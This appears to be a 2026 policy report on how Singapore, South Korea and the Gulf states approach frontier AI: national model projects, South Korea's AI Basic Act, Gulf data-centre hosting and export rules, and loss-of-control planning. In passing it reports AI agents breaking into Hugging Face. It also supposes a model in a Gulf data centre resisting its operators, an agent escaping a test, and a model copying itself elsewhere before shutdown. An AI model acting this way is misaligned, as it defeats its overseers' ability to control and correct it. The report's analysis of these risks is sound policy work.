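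There is little evidence that the Consensus has had practical effects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it in a note, which shows that other researchers know of it. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that governments and developers use it as a research roadmap and a common language. Neither work documents a developer that trained, tested or released a model differently because of the Consensus. Even a company that follows the ten principles for agents may not have changed anything, because the contributors drew partly on practices that leading developers had described.

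The 2026 edition of the Consensus also argues against relying on research alone. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt the best practices. The Consensus cannot provide either because it is "not a policy document".

Schwab and colleagues found a similar weakness in middle powers' own institutions. When these states deal with models directly, they mostly build the capacity to observe them, and almost none of the evaluation bodies studied has the power to act on its findings. The study also gives a more hopeful account, "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments lead to shared assessments and then to market expectations that work much like regulation. The Consensus could contribute to this if large customers demanded the tests it recommends.

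Of the later policy proposals, Singapore's own most closely matches the research agenda. The 2026 edition of the Consensus recommends shared incident reporting across all the areas it covers. In September, Tan argued that countries with different rules could still agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Wong then proposed an international reporting pilot on 28 October (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Both men could have been responding to the summer's incidents rather than to the Consensus. Like the reporting duty raised in the Dutch parliament, a pilot would be of little use unless American and Chinese developers took part.

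## South Korea: building national models under a binding AI law

South Korea's government wants to join the leading AI powers, whereas Singapore's thinks it cannot outspend them. South Korea lends processors to companies that compete to build national models, and the government has asked parliament for 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) to attempt a frontier model from 2027. The country also has a binding AI law with safety duties for the most powerful models, though the government has suspended nearly all fines. Ministers justify the spending mainly by pointing to cyberattacks and dependence on American suppliers. The remit of the country's safety institute includes loss of control, as does a framework by the internet company Naver, but the law's safety test refers to fundamental rights instead.

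### The case for becoming a third AI power

In February 2026, before the June export order, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or "Republic of Korea AI Action Plan", committed the country to becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve areas of work include data centres, domestic models, culture and defence. The plan starts from the economy, where the committee expects AI to bring back growth.

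The June order added a security argument for building national models. Korean cybersecurity companies, which had come to regard AI as a main tool for finding software flaws, were reportedly alarmed by the country's reliance on foreign software (Yoon, 2026, *"미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"…韓 보안 진영, 독자 'AI 방패' 만든다*). Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, argued that a country without its own AI ends up depending on somebody else's (Shim, 2026, *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유*).

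President Lee Jae-myung went further on 16 July, two weeks after Washington lifted the controls, telling officials to prepare as if they would lose access to Mythos. He compared the United States to someone who guards another family's front gate and may throw it open in a bad mood and leave (Seo, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*). In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in South Korea but supplied the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American institutions (Kim, 2026, *앤트로픽, 최상위 AI '페이블·미토스 5.1' 공개…한국은 페이블만 이용 가능*).

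Bae expects the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to grow much wider, which makes waiting look risky. Lee also sees a diplomatic use for Korean models. He wants "horizontal" partnerships with other middle powers that do not want to depend on the United States or China, and Bae cited Naver's work with the Saudi government on an Arabic language model as an example.

Some analysts doubt that building models is the right answer to dependence. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, who writes on middle powers, sees the urge for sovereignty as a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) argues that the choice of strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives.

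In South Korea, the second variable can weaken the case for a national model whether the gap is large or small. If the gap is large, a national model that trails the leaders will not give cyber defenders what they lost in June. If it is small, a free open-weight model may be good enough, and Korean companies would not need to train their own. Seo (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*, quotes Bae's admission that many Korean workplaces already use Chinese open-weight models. A national model would still be worth having for work in which nobody wants to rely on a Chinese one, such as defence or intelligence.

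### Five teams, then three, then two

In June 2025, the science ministry launched a national project to build foundation models, which are general models that others adapt to particular tasks. The ministry wanted Korean models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). It chose five teams, gave them advanced processors and planned to eliminate teams in stages.

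In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and the games company's offshoot NC AI. It then let in a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacancy. In the second round, in August, it dropped Motif, leaving LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027.

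| Team | Model | Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Motif had the best score on this international benchmark but lost because the benchmark counted for only 25 of 100 points. A test by a Korean public agency counted for 15, experts' assessments for 35 and users' assessments for 25. The ministry found Motif's model less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports small margins, with the first and last teams four points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessment and five on user assessment. Some people suspected teams had tuned their models to the benchmark, but the company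 that runs it told the ministry it had found no sign of this.

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked to see the detailed scores. In October the ministry was still working with the same three finalists. The ministry's weighting makes sense for getting Korean AI into factories and government offices, but less sense for having a substitute ready when Washington withdraws the best models, because raw capability matters most in a substitute.

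### How far the models are from the frontier

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world in August and first outside the United States and China. The ministry also pointed out that the gap to the leaders had narrowed since the first round. But no team still in the competition came close to the 95 per cent target on this index. The top score was at least Motif's 47, so Upstage's 37 was at most 79 per cent of it, and probably much less.

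The number of processors available helps explain this. Each team could use about 750 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the ministry is providing about 1,000 per team in the second half, with a rental value of about 40 billion won per team. If 1,000 of these chips each sustained 10^15 operations a second continuously for six months, they would complete about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly a sixth of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model in California's law, though companies can add their own chips.

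By autumn the ministry had conceded that the original goal had become harder to reach, particularly after Mythos. The existing project continues, with more emphasis on use in industry and public services, and a separate project will try to build a frontier model, starting in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

The government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won on training data for its frontier AI project (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Companies must match the public investment with private money. The project is open to firms outside the current competition (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*). A wider budget proposal contains another 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *‘We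 will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

Even with this money, the government has lowered its target. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. In an interview (*류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ahn, 2026), he said the aim was a model close to China's best, which he thought would solve a great many problems. Such a model would make South Korea a plausible third AI power, but it would not replace Mythos if the leading Chinese models still trail at cyber tasks, as Kimi K3 did in July.

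Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the existing project had also begun as an attempt to build a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different from today's. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University suspects that if the new project succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its frontier model and ignore the existing project's. Both criticisms concern waste, but Choi's also applies to security, because a model that takes two years to build has to match what attackers will have by the time it is finished.

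The project also shifts South Korea's dependence from foreign online services to American chips. The 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 Nvidia processors, which fall under American export controls. This is still a gain, because chips already in a Korean data centre are harder to withdraw than an online service. Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, and Korean companies make memory chips that Nvidia needs, but the country still cannot train a frontier model without American hardware.

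### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists three areas that the act regulates: "high-impact" AI, "high-performance" AI and transparency about generative AI.

The law classifies AI as high-impact according to its use. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the category covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring and lending. Operators of these systems need a way for people to intervene, a plan to protect users and records of their safety measures, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The imaginary agent in the power company's control room could well qualify, in which case the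 company would have needed a way to overrule it before the blackout.

High-performance AI is a matter of what the model is, and here the law comes closest to frontier safety. A model must meet all three of the following tests, as DigitalToday explains:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations in total.
2. It uses state-of-the-art technology.
3. It could broadly and seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

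The developer then has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for managing them and report the results to the science minister. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a model can fall into both categories, in which case both sets of duties apply.

The rules extend to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Foreign companies without a Korean office must also name a local representative to deal with the government if they meet any one of three thresholds. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists these as total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September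 2025 that officials expected the rules to apply to both companies.

The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $22,000. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, officials will order a company to correct a breach before they fine it. The government is also deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. But the duties already apply. The ministry rejected calls to suspend them, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

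Critics find the safety duties thin as well. At a June forum covered by DigitalToday, a speaker named Jeong complained that developers only have to submit their risk-management results. They need no certificate from an independent evaluator, and the law does not restrict the distribution of a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself. The minister can order a company to suspend or correct a breach, but a company that has filed its report on a dangerous model has not necessarily breached anything. Jeong wanted models to be regulated according to their ability to carry out attacks instead of their training compute.

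### Whether any model meets the threshold

No Korean model appears to have reached 10^26 operations, since the state-provided chips would need to run continuously for about three years to get there. Some foreign models probably have, because Anthropic has disclosed only that most of its 2026 models stayed below that threshold. The other two tests require judgement, and the ministry is not known to have placed any model under the safety duties.

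Some of those smaller models advanced the frontier, so a developer could sell one of the world's most capable models in South Korea without having to submit a safety report on it to the ministry.

The frontier project would give South Korea a domestic model large enough to fall under its own AI law. Even at the speed assumed above for the older chips, 10,000 processors would pass 10^26 operations in under four months, and Vera Rubin chips are faster. The country would also no longer count as a middle power under Schwab and colleagues' test.

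Members of parliament have proposed widening the Act. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The Act's three current tests mention neither national security nor public safety. Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party wants companies to set an AI agent's powers in advance and manage the risk that the agent malfunctions when it connects to outside systems.

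Her proposal addresses a gap that remained in November. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism at an event in Seoul that the law lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting by itself causes an accident.

### Which dangers officials name

| Source | Danger described | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee, July 2026 | An ally withdraws a model that protects the country | Supply chain |
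| Vice-minister Ryu, October 2026 | South Korea lacks a model that it can treat as a security asset | Supply chain |
| Minister Bae, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Kim Sung-won's bill, August 2026 | Powerful models threaten infrastructure and public safety | Mainly misuse |
| Kim Hyun's bill, June 2026 | Agents malfunction or create security holes | Misuse and accidents |
| Safety institute's remit, 2024 | Technical limitations, misuse and loss of control | Misuse and loss of control |
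| Naver's safety framework, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Misuse and loss of control |

Lee spoke five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so he could not have taken that incident into account. It was already public in October, when Bae told parliament that the country needed a frontier model because of cybersecurity threats and unsolved "challenges facing humanity". To address the cybersecurity threats, the ministry also plans a security-focused version of the national models, trained on data about attacks and flaws.

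North Korea makes AI misuse a more immediate concern for Seoul than for the other governments in this comparison. In January 2024, the National Intelligence Service reported that North Korean hackers were using generative AI to search for targets and research hacking techniques. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, which brings in money for the regime. AI makes these familiar operations easier, which fits the Dutch services' description of it as an amplifier.

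The government does mention loss of control when it discusses research. When the science ministry opened the Korean AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it listed loss of control among the risks the institute would work on. The institute is part of ETRI, a state research body, and the Act's draft decree gives it the task of verifying technical safety, Asia Business Daily reported. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by Choi, Song and colleagues at the institute, translates and explains the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Under that code, developers of the largest models must assess the risk of loss of control, so Korean companies that sell in Europe may face a more explicit duty there than at home.

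Naver's framework treats loss of control as a risk category separate from misuse. The Basic Act's third test, by contrast, is whether a system has a broad and serious effect on fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that an uncontrollable system would have such an effect, but a developer who reads only the statute has little reason to check whether a model resists being shut down.

Companies can name a risk in their safety frameworks and still do little about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria and found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards. The state also no longer funds Naver Cloud's models through this programme, because the company was eliminated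 in January.

### Whether another developer makes AI safer

A new national developer adds a competitor to a race that many people consider dangerous partly because developers are rushing. The plans for the frontier project give this objection some support. The chips and data together cost 4.7 trillion won, the full sum the government proposes to invest, so money for safety testing would have to come from the companies' matching funds or other budgets. Smaller developers are not necessarily more careful, either. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, Canada's Cohere scored 8 per cent, the lowest of the twelve, and Anthropic scored 34 per cent, the highest. If the Korean model matches the best Chinese ones and its developer publishes the weights, North Korean hackers could download it too.

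The objection has limits. A model that trails the American leaders is unlikely to make them speed up, and the existing competition did give some weight to safety. Evaluators rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management.

Supporters of national models can reply that only a country that builds models understands the technology well enough to influence it. This is partly convincing, because engineers who have trained a large model know where problems arise, and some may later work for the safety institute. The government could also inspect a Korean model during training, whereas it is only a customer for American models. The state will buy shares in the project, so it can write safety conditions into the investment.

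The word "only" is too strong, because Britain's institute was able to test unfiltered American models in July without a British company having to build a rival first. The part of the claim about influence is weaker, because South Korea's control over a Korean developer would not extend to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those companies might still listen more closely to officials who can check their claims against experience.

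The ministry has not yet settled the conditions for the frontier project. It plans to invite bids once parliament passes the budget in December and to choose the winner around February 2027. By then the first year of deferred fines will have ended, unless the government extends it. The winner will probably train the first Korean model that the safety duties cover.

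## The Gulf states: hosting and financing foreign AI

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building data centres and expect American companies to be among the main users. The centres are designed for many times the 10,000 American processors that South Korea wants to train its own frontier model. The two Gulf governments reason that they will be safer if American companies and the US government come to depend on Gulf land, electricity and money. Qatar has relied more on investment. In July 2026 the strategy helped the UAE win access to advanced chips without a licence. But the data centres are physically vulnerable, and drones had already damaged American-owned ones in the UAE and Bahrain during the war with Iran.

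### The case for hosting

The Gulf states have small populations and few AI researchers, but they have cheap energy, empty land and some of the world's largest state-owned investment funds, all of which AI developers need. A Chatham House paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), recommends four strategies to middle powers: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with an AI superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging between suppliers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are combining specialisation with alignment.

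The security argument for hosting foreign AI is that it can create mutual dependence. Winter-Levy describes a possible future where the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives and Washington restricts who may use them. Some countries might then do best to create a dependence that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. If a developer served millions of customers from Abu Dhabi, an American order cutting off the UAE would also hurt that developer.

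Both countries also have a commercial motive, since they want non-oil income. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so he has both a commercial and a security interest in AI.

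### The Abu Dhabi campus and the American terms

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1-gigawatt data centre within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42 is building the $30 billion first cluster, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the first two buildings were complete, with room for 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned capacity. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

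Even the 200 megawatts in the two Abu Dhabi buildings will support enough hardware on UAE soil to train a frontier model once the buildings are full. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, plans to run about 27,000 Nvidia processors on up to 84 megawatts. At that ratio, the Abu Dhabi buildings could power about 64,000 processors. If each processor sustained 10^15 operations a second, together they would pass California's computing threshold for a frontier model in under three weeks. The UAE will still need researchers who can train such a model and the right to decide how the chips are used.

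Under conditions set by Washington, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to both G42 and Humain (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026).

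A new rule then replaced case-by-case licences for some buyers from 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who benefits:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies cannot do so automatically.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can do the same. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
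- G42 and a related company, Core42, have approval that expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- The state-backed investor MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to review applications involving it favourably.

*Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42, the UAE's national AI champion, has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. G42 may keep its chips by becoming American-owned. This makes sense as a way to secure supply, because an American owner would have its own reasons to lobby against a cut-off. But it fits poorly with the goal of sovereign AI, since the owner would have to obey US government orders, as Anthropic did in June.

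The July rule is the best evidence that hosting and financing can lead to better treatment, but the Commerce Department also gave other reasons. It praised the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and cited Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion across the American economy. The rule does not show how much the data centres contributed to the decision.

It is also unclear how much American developers need the campus. OpenAI was supposed to be its first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. By mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to people quoted in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE. Hosting the campus does little to protect the country if the tenant has not moved in or could easily move its work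 to Texas.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia started later and is less far along. Its Public Investment Fund, which has about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025. The company aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2026 | Two campus buildings for 200 megawatts, complete in December | 467 megawatts in data centres of all kinds, in the first quarter |
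| Main plan | 5 gigawatts, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | More than 6 gigawatts by 2034 |
| Chips authorised in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 for G42 | Up to 35,000 for Humain |
| American export status | Licence-free for the government and approved companies | No equivalent status as of September 2026 |

Announced plans far exceed the machines in operation. On the day of the November authorisation, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as Washington had approved for it. Its firmer plan, from October 2026, is for the 27,000 processors, with large-scale deployment starting in mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name. Elon Musk's xAI plans a separate 500-megawatt site with Humain.

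TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported in August that Humain was already serving customers with systems built on processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. A second supplier helps if Nvidia runs short or raises prices, but it would not protect Humain from US export restrictions, since AMD is also American.

Money and electricity also limit the pace. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain signed loans of up to $667 million with a state infrastructure fund in November. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the smaller loan pays for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and the larger one pays for grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. Humain is therefore preparing for far more chips than it has the money, or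 perhaps the licences, to install.

Humain is also seeking outside capital and hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of technology and geopolitics, told Hancock that foreign investors would prepare the company for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. In return for investing in companies, Humain asks them to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom.

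### Qatar and the stakes in frontier developers

Qatar has no project on the scale of Stargate UAE. Its sovereign fund set up an AI company, Qai, which agreed in December 2025 to a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield, covering sites in Qatar and abroad. The fund has also invested directly in AI developers, joining Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and, alongside MGX, an xAI round in 2024.

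MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 and has since become a much larger investor. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that it is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets across the AI industry.

Owning shares in several developers spreads a fund's risk, because the fund profits whichever company leads. But shares offer weaker protection than hosting a data centre, because a shareholder cannot withdraw money that a developer has already spent, while a host can at least threaten to stop a service that is still running. Small stakes also give investors little say in how a company trains or tests its models. Hosts might do better by making safety a condition of providing land and power.

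### Local models

The Gulf states build models as well as hosting them. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six, a standard rule of thumb, gives about 4 × 10^24 operations for training, roughly 4 per cent of the California threshold. Schwab and colleagues counted the UAE among the states with no developer above that threshold at the end of July 2026.

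Saudi Arabia's best-known model is Allam, which specialises in Arabic. According to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), Humain has since added a chatbot, computers and business software. An Arabic model may be better than an American one for uses such as official correspondence or religious questions. Like Cohere's models in Canada, it could also keep some ordinary services running during a cut-off, but it would not replace a frontier model.

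### Data centres as targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in early March. Another drone landed close enough to damage an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and flooding from the fire-fighting (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

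Cloud companies guard against local failures by dividing a region into zones, separate groups of data centres that should not all fail together. In Bahrain more than one zone failed, and the whole region went offline in April. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. On 15 September Amazon told customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, some by using backups.

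The strikes hit ordinary cloud sites, and there is no public sign that they interrupted the training of a frontier model. But they expose a problem with sovereign AI, because a government that keeps all its data at home protects it from foreign courts and export orders, but a single attack can destroy every copy. A copy abroad would survive the attack but fall under another state's law.

Iran's armed forces made Stargate UAE an explicit target in April, when they issued a video with a map of its purported location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. G42 says work is progressing as planned. But Reuters' sources expect the rest of the campus to become a network of sites across the country, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some underground halls. Officials are considering storing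 the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

Dispersal would make the computing harder to destroy in one attack, but it would also reduce some of the savings that come from using a single site. A training run spread over distant buildings also needs very fast links between them. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or the timetable.

The war provides evidence both for and against the argument that American investment brings protection. Washington now has more reason to defend the UAE, and it rewarded the country's wartime help in the July rule. Yet American ownership did not deter Iran and may have attracted its drones. The Gulf states would probably have been attacked even without the data centres, because they host American forces, but they would have had less to lose.

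### Dependence on Washington and the break with China

Hosting also gives the United States a second way to apply pressure. A country that only buys AI services can lose access to models, as every customer did in June. A host can also lose tenants and its supply of new chips and spare parts. G42's approval has an expiry date, so the Commerce Department can let it lapse instead of revoking it.

American politics adds uncertainty. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia's sales to Gulf governments, stepped down as chief executive in November amid allegations involving a suspected Chinese spy. Members of Congress from both parties used the affair to press for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Winter-Levy told Hancock he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how customers used the chips.

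The UAE gave up much of its bargaining power when it agreed to cut AI ties with China, because it can no longer respond to an American threat by turning to Huawei without breaking that agreement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how such promises may spread. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. The following month, Reuters reported on a draft American letter stating that members of Pax Silica, a supply-chain alliance led by Washington, could not join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Qatar and the UAE had joined Pax Silica in January. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine whether it would be sent.

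The UAE's choice of Nvidia over Huawei is still defensible. Nvidia's chips are better and available in much larger numbers, and the UAE could hardly have had both. But if Washington changed the terms later, Emirati officials would have few alternatives.

### Which risks the governments name

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have endorsed an international warning about loss of control, although outside observers sometimes describe the Gulf states as silent on the subject. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first international AI safety summit, which warned of deliberate misuse and of unintended problems of control if advanced AI does not follow human intent. Qatar did not sign it. The UAE and Saudi governments later nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

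These commitments are modest, since signing a declaration requires no further action and 26 other countries signed the same text. The signatures show that officials in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh knew of the idea and were willing to endorse it, but not that they plan for it.

The Gulf states' national AI strategies are weak evidence of how these governments treat advanced AI in their security planning. The UAE launched its first in 2017, Qatar in 2019 and Saudi Arabia in 2020, all before ChatGPT made general-purpose models a public concern. The strategies focus on jobs, data and public services, which governments generally saw as the main subjects of AI policy at the time.

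G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute joined other developers in making safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and G42 published a safety framework the next year. Its first thresholds for dangerous capabilities cover misuse, specifically help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the framework may reflect his priorities, but it isn't a national strategy.

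Chip agreements and American shareholders reduce the danger of a cut-off, and air defences reduce the danger from Iran, but none of these measures would help if a model running in Abu Dhabi began to resist its operators. The host would then have one advantage over the Netherlands or Singapore, because it could cut the power to the building. That would stop the copies inside, provided officials knew of the problem in time and the model had not already reached computers elsewhere.

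### Accountability

Critics object that powerful AI is more dangerous in the hands of governments that answer to few people. In an internal message that *WIRED* reported in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He still accepted Gulf investment to help Anthropic stay at the frontier, although he expected the investment to enrich dictators. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025.

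Part of the concern is what the hosts themselves might do. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence, and no elected legislature can question them about how they use the chips. The UAE's Federal National Council is advisory, and the king appoints Saudi Arabia's Shura Council. Dutch members of parliament, by contrast, obtained answers to 23 questions about a nineteen-day outage. If an AI agent escaped from a test in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, the public might learn of it only if the American tenant disclosed it.

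Critics also distrust the way Washington made the decision. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. After Washington promised MGX favourable treatment in the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about possible risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The timing gives foreign governments a reason to doubt that export status depends on security alone, though it does not prove that MGX got favourable treatment in return for using the currency.

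Ata reports in *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification* that the UAE welcomed its new status as a gain for trade, technology and defence cooperation. The Commerce Department defends the rule by calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive exports. The department also says it keeps an American export-control officer in the country and retains its other restrictions on dangerous uses and users. G42 says it reviews the campus against the security standards expected of critical infrastructure.

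These replies are fairly strong on smuggling. Chips in a few large buildings that American companies help to run are much easier to count than chips scattered among small buyers, and G42 would risk its whole business by passing them to China. The replies are weaker on domestic use, because an export officer checks where the hardware is and has no mandate to judge how a government treats its own citizens. They also don't address the safety of the models themselves. An American company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would be subject to whatever safety rules the UAE chose to apply, and a host competing for tenants has little incentive to make those rules strict.

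## Whether loss of control belongs in these states' security strategies

If an AI system in a Gulf data centre began to resist its operators, someone could stop it there by cutting the power, but somebody would first have to notice the problem and have the authority to give the order. The public strategies of the Gulf states, the Netherlands, Canada, Singapore and South Korea leave both points open. Officials and researchers disagree about whether governments that train no frontier models need to plan for AI that acts against everyone's wishes. The evidence available in late 2026 justifies inexpensive preparation, though it does not show that a disaster is likely.

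### Reasons to leave it out

Sceptics first question how likely loss of control is. The Dutch intelligence services called the chance very small in 2024, and researchers who take the danger seriously have not agreed on a better figure. In Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) declined to estimate how likely any scenario was. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considers whether wars between smaller states could make loss of control more harmful, but describes the mechanisms as too speculative for even rough modelling. A government that ranks threats by likelihood and damage therefore has little basis for ranking loss of control.

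The Chinese science writer Fang Shimin (2026) reports that even the chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, thinks people exaggerate the danger. The chief executive compared AI developers' warnings to those of an air-conditioner salesman about global warming.

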